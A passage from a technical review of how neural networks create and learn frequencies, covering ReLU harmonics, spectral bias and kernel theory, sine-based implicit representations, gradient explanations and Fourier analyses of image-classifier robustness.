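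A peak in a nonlinear layer's output spectrum can come from input waves at other frequencies. A peak at 8 could have passed straight through, or it could be the second harmonic of a wave at 4, the sum of waves at 3 and 5, or the difference between waves at 10 and 2. The spectrum does not show which of these produced it. In networks that do modular addition, the harmonics can be part of how the network computes the answer, as the section on arithmetic networks explains.

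### A general formula for ReLU

Kechris, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *DC is all you need*, claim an exact description of ReLU for any sum of waves. They start from ReLU(x) = (x + √(x²))/2 and write the square as

x² = A(1 + m),

where A is the average of x² and m contains all the harmonics and intermodulation. They then expand the square root as a power series. The powers of m contain further sums and differences of the frequencies, which would explain where every output wave comes from.

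However, the series for √(1 + m) converges only if m is between −1 and 1, and m goes outside this range for ordinary signals. The paper's test signal is the sum of four cosines with amplitudes of 1 and frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and 20 Hz. At t = 0 its value is 4 and A is 2, so 1 + m = 16/2 = 8 and m = 7. Making the signal smaller does not change m, because x² and A shrink by the same factor.

Kechris and colleagues try to avoid the problem by writing x² = sA(1 + g) and choosing the constant s to keep g between −1 and 1. In the test they use s = 20, for which g runs from −1 to −0.6. But g equals −1 wherever the signal crosses zero, whatever the value of s. The series converges so slowly there that halving the error requires four times as many terms. ReLU's corners, which produce the high harmonics, are at these same zero crossings.

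They make a more serious error in the next step, when they regroup the series into powers of m. The coefficient of m^k then contains s in several places, but s cancels for every k when the sum is worked out. The final formula is therefore the original series for √(1 + m), which diverges in the four-cosine example. Their proof of exponential convergence fails because it treats a quantity that grows with k as a constant. Without the regrouping the series converges, which may explain why their 100-term simulation approximates the ReLU output well.

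The first term of the formula estimates the DC component as (√2/4) · √(sum of the squared amplitudes). For one cosine this gives 0.354, while the exact value, which the paper also states, is 1/π, or about 0.318. The later terms correct the difference in this case. For two unrelated cosines the estimate is 0.5 and the exact value is 0.405. The estimate is an upper bound because the average of |x| cannot exceed the square root of the average of x². The claim that the DC component depends only on the amplitudes needs a condition, because the phases can matter too. For cos u + cos(2u + p), the DC component is 0.413 at p = 0 and 0.398 at p = 90°.

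Several of the paper's conclusions do not depend on the series. ReLU adds a DC component and higher frequencies to any zero-mean sum of waves. A second ReLU directly after the first changes nothing, because no negative values remain, so the spectrum keeps spreading only if a layer in between makes some values negative again. The convolution kernels then determine which of these frequencies remain. Kechris and colleagues simulated a network whose output filled the whole spectrum when every convolution took differences between neighbours, but stayed at low frequencies when the kernels averaged neighbours instead. In a convolutional network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor, they found the DC component and multiples of the heart rate after three layers, and average pooling then removed the higher multiples.

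For a single wave, higher harmonics carry little power, as the table of ReLU amplitudes shows, but their power does not decay exponentially.

The DC component can also reveal the frequency of a wave. If a filter has gain b at the frequency of a cosine of amplitude 1, then filtering the cosine, applying ReLU and averaging gives b/π. The paper uses an untrained filter with two random weights to separate waves near 3, 5 and 10 Hz. This works because the gain of a two-weight filter rises or falls steadily between zero frequency and the Nyquist frequency, so different frequencies give different averages. The waves must have equal amplitude, as they do in the paper's data, because otherwise a strong wave at a low-gain frequency can give the same average as a weak wave at a high-gain frequency.

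The evidence about training is much weaker. Kechris and colleagues compared a network with ReLU in its convolutional layers, one without it, and one without it but with a constant added to each input. The constant helped the third network learn, and they conclude that ReLU's DC component helps in the same way. But the constant was the input's class label (1, 2 or 3), so the third network received the answer as part of its input, and its fast learning is weak evidence about ReLU.

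### Energy beyond a cutoff

The frequencies that an activation function adds are easy to see in a network that deletes high frequencies, such as a Fourier neural operator. This network turns one function into another, for example a fluid's starting state into its later state. Each layer takes the Fourier transform of its input, discards frequencies above a cutoff, multiplies the rest by learned weights, transforms back, and applies an activation function.

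Kim (2025), in *Analysis of Fourier Neural Operators via Effective Field Theory*, set the cutoff at 16 and measured the energy at each frequency after the activation function but before the next layer's cutoff. The inputs were smooth random functions, and each configuration had 100 random initialisations. Without activation functions, the energy above 16 was zero to numerical precision. With x + x², the energy extended to about 32, as the rule for polynomials predicts. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, it extended well beyond 32, and with ReLU it fell off most slowly. Networks with 64 channels had less energy above the cutoff than networks with 4.

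Kim also derives a formula for the average spectrum over random weights. In a very wide network, the values entering ReLU follow a Gaussian distribution. If they have variance V, and ρ is the correlation between the values at two positions, the expected product of the two ReLU outputs is

(V/(4π)) · (2√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π + 2arcsin ρ)).

The Fourier transform of this expression, taken over the distance between the positions, is the expected power spectrum of the output. When the expression is expanded in powers of ρ, the constant term contributes 32% of the output's power, all in the DC component. The term in ρ contributes 50%, with the same spectral shape as the input. The term in ρ² contributes 16%, and its spectrum is the input's power spectrum convolved with itself, which extends to twice the input's highest frequency. Higher powers contribute the remaining 2%.

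Here the input's power spectrum is enough to predict the output's, which was impossible for x = cos u + cos(2u + p). Random weights give the waves random phases, so the effects of phase average out. In nearly all of Kim's tests, which used untrained networks, the formulas predicted the measured energy above the cutoff to within one standard deviation. But a trained network processing one particular input has particular phases, and the average may describe it badly.

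### Depth and residual connections

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel, Hartmann and Wand, in *Ringing ReLUs* (2021), studied how the spread of frequencies grows over many layers. They kept the input fixed, moved the network's weights in a random direction, and measured how fast the values in each layer oscillated along the way. This direction is not one of the four axes in the earlier table, but the algebra is the same, because an activation function transforms a curve the same way whatever the horizontal axis is.

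In a 50-layer convolutional network with random weights, the spectrum shifted towards higher frequencies from layer to layer, an effect the researchers call blueshift. It was strong with ReLU, slightly weaker with tanh, and small with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. They had predicted this order by approximating each function with a polynomial on the interval from −5 to 5. The coefficients of the high powers were largest for ReLU and smallest for softplus. They also argue informally that the j-th power of a signal widens its spectrum by a factor of about √j, far less than the maximum of j.

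Blueshift can make training harder. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by a factor proportional to its frequency, so an output that oscillates rapidly as the weights change has large gradients. Weights in early layers affect the output through more activation functions than weights in late layers do, and Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and colleagues measured larger gradients in the early layers.

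Residual connections reduce the effect by adding a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the activation function. The second harmonic of ReLU(cos u) is 42% as large as the fundamental, but in cos u + ReLU(cos u) it is only 14% as large. Over many layers, the share of the signal that has passed through many activation functions becomes small. In the 50-layer network, residual connections kept the spectra of the late layers almost the same as that of the first.

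The paper identifies a second, weaker mechanism. The high frequencies in the two branches of a residual connection are less correlated than the low ones, so they partly cancel when the network adds the branches. To test this without residual connections, the team tripled the number of features in each layer of a 56-layer network and averaged them in groups of three after the activation function. This network trained better than the original and better than an ordinary wide network with about as many parameters, but worse than one with residual connections. The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because averaging also changes other things.

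In Kim's Fourier neural operators, residual connections seem to have the opposite effect. Each layer's cutoff removes the high frequencies, but a strong residual connection carries them past the cutoff, so more of them survive in deep layers. In both cases the connection preserves what was already in the signal.

The measurements of blueshift mostly describe networks before training. *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Ali Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024), a thesis that includes the earlier paper, reports that the measured curves became much smoother after a few training steps. It notes that the scale of the oscillations may change during training, so a curve can look smooth because the measurement covers too short a distance. The thesis also compares networks that use different slopes for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. Only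 the networks with very rough curves had serious trouble training, and those with slopes above 0.3 trained equally well. Blueshift therefore seems to be a problem mainly in extreme cases.

In trained networks, the weights also affect how much high-frequency energy reaches the output. Li and colleagues studied the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, which turns a compressed code into a picture. The power spectrum of a photograph falls steadily towards high spatial frequencies, but the spectra of the decoder's pictures rise again at the highest frequencies. For reconstructed photographs, this rise was 0.14 on a log10 scale. It disappeared when they replaced every activation function with the identity and kept the trained weights, and it was 0.06 when they kept the activation functions and randomised the weights. Eight other image decoders gave similar results.

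The activation functions are therefore necessary for the rise, and training strengthens it. The decoder without activation functions is still not purely linear, although Li and colleagues describe it that way, because its normalisation layers divide by a standard deviation computed from the signal. The experiment also doesn't establish their theory that the extra energy consists of harmonics that climbed in frequency layer by layer. Removing every activation function from a trained decoder changes all of its internal signals, and harmonics above the Nyquist frequency of a feature map would fold back to lower frequencies instead of climbing further.

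## Measuring the frequencies of a learned function

A neural network assigns one output to each input, so the function it computes has a Fourier spectrum over any bounded region of its inputs. Input-space frequency is therefore well defined however many nonlinear layers the network contains, even though those layers mix the frequencies of the signals that pass through them.

This spectrum describes the function a network computes, but not how the network computes it. For example, two ReLU units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. If x = cos u, each unit's output contains even harmonics, which cancel in the subtraction. The network's output is then a single wave, as it would be without activation functions, and its spectrum doesn't show the harmonics that the units produced.

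### Lines, test waves and linear regions

If a network has one input, we can evaluate it at n equally spaced points and take the DFT of the outputs. With d inputs, a full grid has n^d points. The images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels each, so even a grid with two brightness values per pixel would require 2^784, or about 10^236, evaluations.

The usual substitute is to evaluate the network along a line or on a two-dimensional slice. In d dimensions, a wave has the form e^(ik·x), where k lists one frequency per input. Along the line x + tv, where v has unit length, the wave oscillates at frequency k · v, which is the component of k in the direction of the line. A wave perpendicular to the line looks constant, and waves with the same k · v merge and may cancel. For a random direction v, the size of k · v is typically about |k|/√d, so a wave measured along a random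 line through the space of MNIST images appears at roughly 1/28 of its full frequency. A line between two real images stays closer to the data, but most of its points are blends that resemble neither digit.

One can also add a wave of known frequency to the training target and record when during training the network fits it. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) did this on MNIST with the wave sin(k‖x‖), where ‖x‖ is the image's distance from the origin. The method works in any dimension, but it only measures how quickly a network learns the added frequency. It doesn't give the spectrum of a network trained on a different target.

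The same paper uses a third proxy, based on a matrix of similarities between the training images. In one dimension, the eigenvectors of such a matrix look like sine waves of increasing frequency, so Rahaman and colleagues projected the network's outputs onto the eigenvectors and treated each eigenvector's index as its frequency. The result depends on how the analyst defines similarity and doesn't measure the function between the data points.

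For ReLU networks there is also an exact formula. The input space divides into regions in which every ReLU unit is either on or off, and within each region P the network is linear, f(x) = W_P · x + b_P. (A later section discusses these regions as a tool for interpretation.) The Fourier transform of the network is

f̃(k) = i · sum over regions P of (W_P · k / |k|²) · 1̃_P(k),

where 1̃_P is the transform of the function that equals 1 inside P and 0 outside it.

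The one-dimensional case shows where the high frequencies come from. The second derivative of f is zero except at the kinks, where the slope jumps. Differentiating twice multiplies the transform by −k², so for a function that is zero outside some interval

f̃(k) = −(1/k²) · sum over kinks j of s_j · e^(−ikx_j),

where s_j is the change in slope at x_j. A triangular bump that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and returns to 0 at x = 2 has slope changes of 1, −2 and 1. The magnitude of its transform is 4sin²(k/2)/k², which decays at the same 1/k² rate as the harmonics of a rectified wave. In d dimensions, Rahaman and colleagues found that the decay can be this slow only in directions perpendicular to the boundaries between regions. In almost every other direction it is 1/k^(d+1).

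The formula also limits how strong high frequencies can be. Apart from the decay with k, the transform's magnitude is at most the number of regions times the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change. The Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, so in this case the matrix spectra constrain the Fourier spectrum, but only by setting an upper limit. The number of regions can also grow exponentially with depth, which makes the full sum impractical to compute for large networks.

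### Low frequencies first

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit low input-space frequencies before high ones, which is known as spectral bias. Two groups reported it independently in 2018. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Rahaman's group tracked individual Fourier coefficients, while the other group, which called it the "F-Principle", compared the low- and high-frequency parts of the training error.

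Rahaman and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50 in steps of 5. They used 200 equally spaced points between 0 and 1, trained for 80,000 steps, and took the DFT of the output every 100 steps. On average over ten runs with different phases, the network fitted the waves in order from lowest frequency to highest. The order stayed the same when the amplitudes rose from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest, so the network did not simply fit the largest component first. The DFT used only the training points, so it could not detect errors between them.

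The team also trained a network on similar waves, then moved all its weights a fixed distance in random directions. The high-frequency components lost much more of their amplitude than the low-frequency ones. The team interprets this as a sign that high frequencies need many finely tuned weights.

On MNIST, low-frequency noise in the training labels harmed performance on clean validation data. High-frequency noise had little effect on the best validation score, because the validation loss reached its minimum before the network began to fit the noise. In a related test with the similarity eigenvectors, this minimum came at about the 200th iteration, when the network's spectrum matched that of the clean labels. This helps explain why stopping training early can improve generalisation. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the same bias towards low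 frequencies hinders scientific applications that depend on fine detail.

The frequency of a target also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman's team placed the training points on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, with radius 1 + ½sin(2πLz), where z runs from 0 to 1 around the curve and L is the number of petals. The target was a sum of waves in z with frequencies from 20 to 200. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies sooner, because it can produce a fast wave along the data from a slow function of its inputs. For example, the distance from the origin varies slowly across most of the plane but completes L full cycles along the flower.

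### A separate learning speed for each frequency

The standard explanation of spectral bias comes from the neural tangent kernel. Suppose a network has error e_i on training example i. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by −η times the sum over i of e_i · ∇f(x_i), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. For a small step, the output on example j then changes by

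−η · sum over i of K(x_j, x_i) · e_i, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The kernel K measures how much a correction on one example changes the output on another. If the network is very wide, the weights barely move during training, so K stays close to its initial value. Each step then multiplies the vector of errors by the same matrix, I − ηK, where η is the learning rate. After t steps, an error component along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks to (1 − ηλ)^t of its original size.

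*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri et al., 2019) connects these eigenvectors to Fourier analysis. If the data are spread evenly around a circle, K depends only on the angle between two points. Multiplying by K is then a circular convolution, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. Although the network is nonlinear in its input, training acts on the error as a linear, shift-invariant system, so the error at each frequency shrinks independently at its own rate.

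For a two-layer ReLU network with biases, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1/k² for odd frequencies from 3 upwards and to (k² + 1)/(k² − 1)² for even frequencies from 2 upwards. For a target with waves at frequencies 4 and 14, the formula gives 17/225 = 0.0756 and 197/38,025 = 0.00518, so the eigenvalue at frequency 4 is 14.6 times as large. If each training step removes 1% of the error at frequency 4, it removes 0.069% of the error at frequency 14.

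| Frequency | Error left after 300 steps | Steps until 5% is left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 14 | 81% | about 4,370 |

Basri and colleagues trained a network on two waves with these frequencies. It fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but needed about 22,000, roughly 440 times as many, to fit the whole function. The formula correctly predicts here that the slow wave is learned first, but it greatly underestimates the delay.

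Their controlled measurements agree much better with the theory. They trained networks on one wave at a time and counted the epochs until 5% of the error remained. The theory predicts that this count grows as k². The measured exponent was 1.94 for a two-layer network with biases, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers, and 2.11 for a residual network with ten. For data on an ordinary sphere, the theory predicts k³, and the measured exponents were between 2.74 and 3.13. They scaled the predicted curves to fit the data, so these experiments test how training time grows with frequency, not the predicted number of epochs.

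Biases affect which frequencies a network can represent. On the circle, a ReLU unit without a bias computes a multiple of ReLU(cos(θ − φ)), which contains only a constant, the first harmonic and even harmonics, so no weighted sum of such units can produce cos 3θ. The team fitted a bias-free network to 51 points of cos 3θ by adjusting only its output weights. The network matched every point using even frequencies, but oscillated wildly between them. If the points are evenly spaced, this is aliasing, because cos 48θ and cos 3θ have the same values at all 51 points.

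The growth rate also depends on which weights one trains. When training adjusts the weights entering a ReLU unit, the gradient contains the derivative of ReLU, a step function whose harmonics fall as 1/k. The eigenvalues involve the squares of these harmonics, so they fall as 1/k². When training adjusts only the output weights, the gradient is the ReLU output itself, whose harmonics fall as 1/k², so the eigenvalues fall as 1/k⁴. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives this fourth-power rate. Doubling the frequency then multiplies training time by 16 instead of 4. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall exponentially with smooth activation functions, which makes high frequencies extremely slow to learn.

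The data can also change the order in which frequencies are learned. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) found that learning time is inversely related to the density of the data, so a wave takes longer to fit where examples are sparse. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that very deep networks first learn the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns along which the examples vary most, and that the bias towards low frequencies is a special case of this. In its one-dimensional example, the inputs pass through random waves before reaching the network, and the kernel favours frequencies near the centre of the waves' frequency distribution. The usual bias towards low frequencies appears when that centre is zero.

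### Limits of the fixed kernel

All these results assume the kernel stays fixed, which is strictly true only for infinitely wide networks. If the weights move far enough to change K, each step multiplies the error by a different matrix. These matrices may have different eigenvectors, so frequencies can mix and no longer have constant learning rates.

The experiment with ten sine waves did not meet the theory's assumptions. Rahaman's team used Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each weight separately, while the derivation assumes plain gradient descent. They also found that the spectral norms of the weight matrices grew as the network fitted higher frequencies, so the weights did not stay near their starting values. Spectral bias still appeared, which suggests that it occurs under broader conditions than the theory covers.

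Kernel theory and experiment differ more clearly on the effect of depth. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* reports that, at high frequencies, learning time grows at the same rate for fixed kernels of all depths, although deeper networks have a weaker bias among low frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues trained networks with 16 units per layer to fit a single sharp spike, and going from three layers to six greatly improved the fit at high frequencies. Making a three-layer network eight times as wide helped less. Such narrow networks are far from the infinite-width limit, so we have little reason to expect the kernel theory to describe them.

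Recent theory has mostly extended the fixed-kernel account instead of replacing it. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* still relies on a linear approximation to training. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) criticises kernel analyses for giving little guidance on how to modify a finite-width network, but its own analysis also uses a fixed set of features. For a network that learns its own features, the eigenvalues at initialisation are best treated as a hypothesis about the order of learning and checked by measuring the spectrum during training.

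### Frequencies before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, asked how much of the preference for low frequencies exists without training. They gave networks random weights, evaluated them on a two-dimensional grid of inputs, and took the DFT of the outputs. They measured complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the size of each Fourier coefficient.

Almost all ReLU networks with random weights computed low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activation functions, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. This is partly because multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by a positive constant only rescales its output, while larger weights turn tanh from a nearly straight line into a steep step. Residual connections and layer normalisation (which rescales a layer's values to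 a standard mean and variance) biased networks toward simpler functions, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, biased them toward more complex ones. Width made no difference.

*Ringing ReLUs* measured frequencies as the weights varied and the input stayed fixed, and found that they rose with depth more strongly for ReLU than for tanh. This seems to conflict with the results of Teney and colleagues, but they varied the input instead and kept the weights fixed.

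The preference also affected trained networks. The team trained networks on lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15, with labels that depended on the sum of the list modulo 10, 7 or 4. A smaller modulus makes the label alternate faster as the sum increases. A ReLU network fit the training data in all three tasks but generalised only with modulus 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three after the team tuned a constant that multiplies the input to each activation function. The best constant was larger for the faster-alternating tasks. Some activation functions failed at every setting, so matching the task's frequency is not enough.

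In another test, Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from weights for which a ReLU network computed a complex function. Training did not lead to a complex solution, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the starting function. The kernel account is compatible with this, since the initial kernel also depends on the architecture. *Neural Redshift* adds evidence that low frequencies can dominate before any gradient descent. Most of this evidence comes from small networks with two inputs, and they do not claim that it rules out a separate effect of training.

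### Networks built from sine waves

Researchers can trace frequencies from layer to layer in implicit neural representations, networks that each store a single image, sound or scene by learning its value at each coordinate. Ordinary ReLU networks blur fine detail because of spectral bias, so designers either feed the network sines of the coordinates or use sine as the activation function.

Yüce, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2021), in *A Structured Dictionary Perspective on Implicit Neural Representations*, proved that both designs can produce only certain frequencies. If the first layer contains frequencies ω₁, ω₂ and so on, every output frequency has the form s₁ω₁ + s₂ω₂ + ..., where the s values are positive or negative whole numbers or zero. Their proof assumes polynomial activation functions, which also limit how large the s values can be. Sine has an exact expansion of its own, which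 engineers know from FM radio:

sin(β sin ωr) = 2J₁(β) sin ωr + 2J₃(β) sin 3ωr + 2J₅(β) sin 5ωr + ...

The J terms are Bessel functions, standard functions with tabulated values. The weight β controls how far the spectrum spreads:

| β | Amplitude at ω | At 3ω | At 5ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.880 | 0.039 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.618 | 0.086 |

Two input waves also produce intermodulation. The function sin(sin 3r + sin 5r) has waves of amplitude 0.67 at frequencies 3 and 5, about 0.1 at 1, 7, 11 and 13, and less at other odd frequencies. *Understanding Sinusoidal Neural Networks* (2022) proves that the hidden layer's weights and biases determine all these amplitudes. *Recurrent Sinusoidal INRs for Efficient High-Fidelity Representation* (2026) extends the rule for frequencies to stacks of sine layers.

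This accounting works because the first layer's weights and biases fix the frequencies and phases of the waves entering the second layer. In an image classifier, those frequencies and phases change with every picture. But the number of combinations grows rapidly with depth, and different combinations can produce the same frequency and cancel. The list of possible frequencies is therefore more useful in practice than a full calculation of their amplitudes.

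The spectrum of a learned function can explain visible faults in its output. Yüce and colleagues trained a network to store an image whose coordinates ran from −1 to 1, using a single input frequency of one cycle per unit. Any function the network can learn from this input repeats after one unit, which is half the width of the image. The output showed several overlapping, displaced copies of the picture, and every second entry of its DFT was zero. Halving the input frequency removed the copies but left the image blurred, because the high harmonics were weak. A set of random input frequencies gives better coverage, but if they are too high, the network can fit the training points and still produce aliasing artefacts between them.

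### Why gradient explanations look grainy

Researchers often explain an image classifier's decision by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. These gradients, drawn as an image, often look like noise. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that this noisy appearance reflects the function the network has learned.

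The argument connects the network's frequencies in input space to the spatial frequencies of its gradient image. Differentiation amplifies high frequencies the most, so a network with strong high input-space frequencies has gradients that change abruptly as the input changes. The paper then gives a theorem stating that, if neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, as they are in photographs, slow decay in the network's input-space spectrum produces slow decay in the spatial spectrum of the gradient image.

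The connection depends on the proof's assumptions. A linear classifier whose weights alternate between 1 and −1 from pixel to pixel has a gradient image with the highest possible spatial frequency, but it doesn't oscillate in input space because it is linear. The proof avoids this case by assuming that the network has at least one sharp change and approximating the network near that change.

To test the idea, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained convolutional networks with softplus, (1/β) · ln(1 + e^(βx)), which approaches ReLU as β increases. They measured the power-weighted average spatial frequency of the gradient images. This average rose as the activation function became sharper on all four image datasets, with ten random seeds each. On Imagenette, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs, the average was 48% lower for a network with β = 0.9 than for a ReLU network. This is good evidence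 that sharp activation functions make gradient images grainier, but it does not directly confirm the proposed reason, because the team could not measure the networks' full input-space spectra.

Some popular explanation methods smooth the explanation image without changing the network. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this is a convolution in input space, so it multiplies each wave with wavevector k in the network's function by e^(−σ²|k|²/2). The result is the gradient of a smoothed function, which differs from the function the classifier uses. SmoothGrad reduced the average spatial frequency by 27% on the Imagenette ReLU network but changed it by only about 3% on the softplus network.

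The paper uses the size of this change to estimate how unfaithful an explanation is to the original network. By this measure, GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from a late layer, was the least faithful method on two pretrained ImageNet classifiers. A large change shows that a method has altered the gradients, but the measure can miss some alterations. For example, flipping an explanation from left to right would highlight the wrong pixels without changing its average frequency.

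## Image networks: spatial frequencies in inputs, kernels and feature maps

An image classifier has too many inputs for anyone to measure its full input-space spectrum, but researchers can easily add a striped pattern to a photograph and check whether the classifier still recognises the image. Repeating this with stripes of every width and direction shows which spatial frequencies can change the classifier's decision. Researchers have also computed the spectra of kernels and feature maps, but activation functions make these spectra harder to interpret.

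### Error maps for single frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, plotted a classifier's errors as a "Fourier heat map". The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and build an image that contains only that wave. Scale it so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1.
2. Multiply the wave by a fixed strength v and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel of a test image.
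3. Do this for many test images and record the error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency, and plot the error rates on a grid with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

A wave of strength v spread over N pixels has an amplitude of v · √(2/N). On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 × 32 pixels, v was 4, so these stripes had an amplitude of about 0.18 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On ImageNet, v was 15.7, which gives an amplitude of about 0.10 for the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

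Yin and colleagues compared a network with ordinary training to one trained on images with added random noise and one trained on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to cause a wrong answer. The ordinary network made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. The other two made far fewer errors on high-frequency stripes and slightly more at the lowest frequencies. When random noise was confined to the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two.

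Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so noise of a fixed strength is relatively small there and relatively large at high frequencies. Part of the heat map therefore reflects the photographs and not the network. Yin and colleagues also argue that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because it loses little information by doing so, but cannot do the same with low ones.

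A gradient gives a quicker version of the same test. If u is a wave and ε is small, the network's output changes by

f(x + εu) − f(x) ≈ ε · ∇f(x) · u,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The product ∇f(x) · u picks out the component of the gradient at the wave's frequency, so one Fourier transform of the gradient gives the sensitivity to every frequency at once. A heat map for a 32 × 32 image needs about 500 separate runs. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied this measure to several vision networks and found that each was consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. They also used the measure as a penalty during training, which improved accuracy on robustness tests. The gradient only describes very small changes, though.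 Stripes with an amplitude of 0.18 can push many ReLU units across zero, so the two methods may disagree.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether the heat maps predict how networks handle more realistic damage to images. The table gives percent accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels. AutoAugment is a training method that applies a learned mixture of image transformations.

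| Damage | Ordinary training | Random noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 88 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |

Noise and blur mostly change high frequencies, while fog and lower contrast mostly change low ones. Training with noise or adversarial examples improved performance on noise and blur but worsened it on fog and lower contrast, consistent with the heat maps. AutoAugment helped with all four, so the trade-off is avoidable.

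The heat maps did not predict what happened when Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average amplitude at each frequency as real fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Yin and colleagues suggest that low frequencies are too useful for a network to ignore. Another possible reason is that fog noise combines its waves independently, so it lacks the phase relations that give real fog its shape. A heat map can't reveal such effects because it tests one wave at a time, and the random sign gives each wave only two opposite phases.

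### Learned masks and frequency shortcuts

A frequency can disturb a classifier without carrying the information that the classifier normally uses. Karantzas and colleagues looked for the useful frequencies by learning a mask. They froze a trained classifier, took the DFT of each image, multiplied every frequency by its own weight in the mask, and transformed the result back into an image for the classifier. They then adjusted the mask to minimise

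sum over images of e^((L_masked − L_original)²) + λ · (sum of the absolute mask weights),

where L is the classification loss. The first term penalises any change in the loss, and the second pushes the weights towards zero. The frequencies that remain are enough for the classifier to perform as before.

The classifier was VGG11, a small convolutional network, trained on 4,710 greyscale photographs from five ImageNet classes. The team fitted one mask to all 1,934 validation images. Adversarial training shifted the mask towards low frequencies, as in the heat maps, but much more in some directions than in others. Training on rescaled images also favoured low frequencies, while training on rotated images favoured higher ones. The team calculated that training a one-layer network on shifted images should favour low frequencies, but the deep network's mask showed no clear preference after the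 same kind of training.

They also fitted a separate mask to each correctly classified image, which kept very few of its frequencies. The filtered images looked to people like unrecognisable textures, but the classifier still labelled them correctly. People could easily recognise images made from the discarded frequencies, but the classifier's accuracy on them fell by about 45%. Filtering adversarial images with masks learned from the originals restored the classifier's accuracy.

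The single-image masks are weaker evidence than the shared mask. Each mask has as many weights as the image has pixels, and the team fitted it to one image using the correct label. The fitting could therefore have produced a pattern that the classifier assigns to the right class, rather than revealing the frequencies the classifier used on the full image. That possibility is consistent with both the recovery from attacks and the finding that a linear classifier can tell the image's class from the mask alone. A useful control would be to fit masks that make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer. If equally sparse masks can do that, sparseness is little evidence of how the classifier normally works.

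Researchers often use masks and filters to look for frequency shortcuts. A frequency shortcut is a narrow set of frequencies that identifies a class in the training data, so a network can classify images without using the object's shape. For example, if one camera took all the pictures of ships and left faint stripes in them, a network could learn the stripes instead of the ships.

Networks can learn to classify many photographs without most of what people see in them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures from which they had removed most low frequencies. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, but accuracy was still 50%. When the pictures kept only a few low frequencies and looked like blobs of colour, accuracy was above 30%. The experiment shows that the remaining frequencies contain useful information in both cases, but because these networks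 learned from filtered images, it doesn't show that a network trained on normal photographs uses that information.

One can check a normal network for shortcuts without changing its weights by removing a band of frequencies from the test images and comparing how much accuracy each class loses. A class that depends on a shortcut in that band should lose far more than the others. Adding the band to pictures of other classes should also make the network mistake them for that class. Both tests create unusual images, so they need a control that removes or adds the same amount of power at other frequencies.

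### Kernels and activations in turbulence models

Every kernel in a convolutional layer has a frequency response, but the ReLU that follows mixes the frequencies. Subel and colleagues, whose turbulence network appeared in the first section, also wrote this second step in frequency terms. Let h be the values before ReLU and g the values after it. ReLU multiplies h by a pattern s that is 1 wherever h is positive and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying two signals convolves their spectra, so for a list of N values

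G(k) = (1/N) · sum over m of S(m) · H(k − m),

where S(k) is the sum of e^(−2πikn/N) over the points n at which h is positive.

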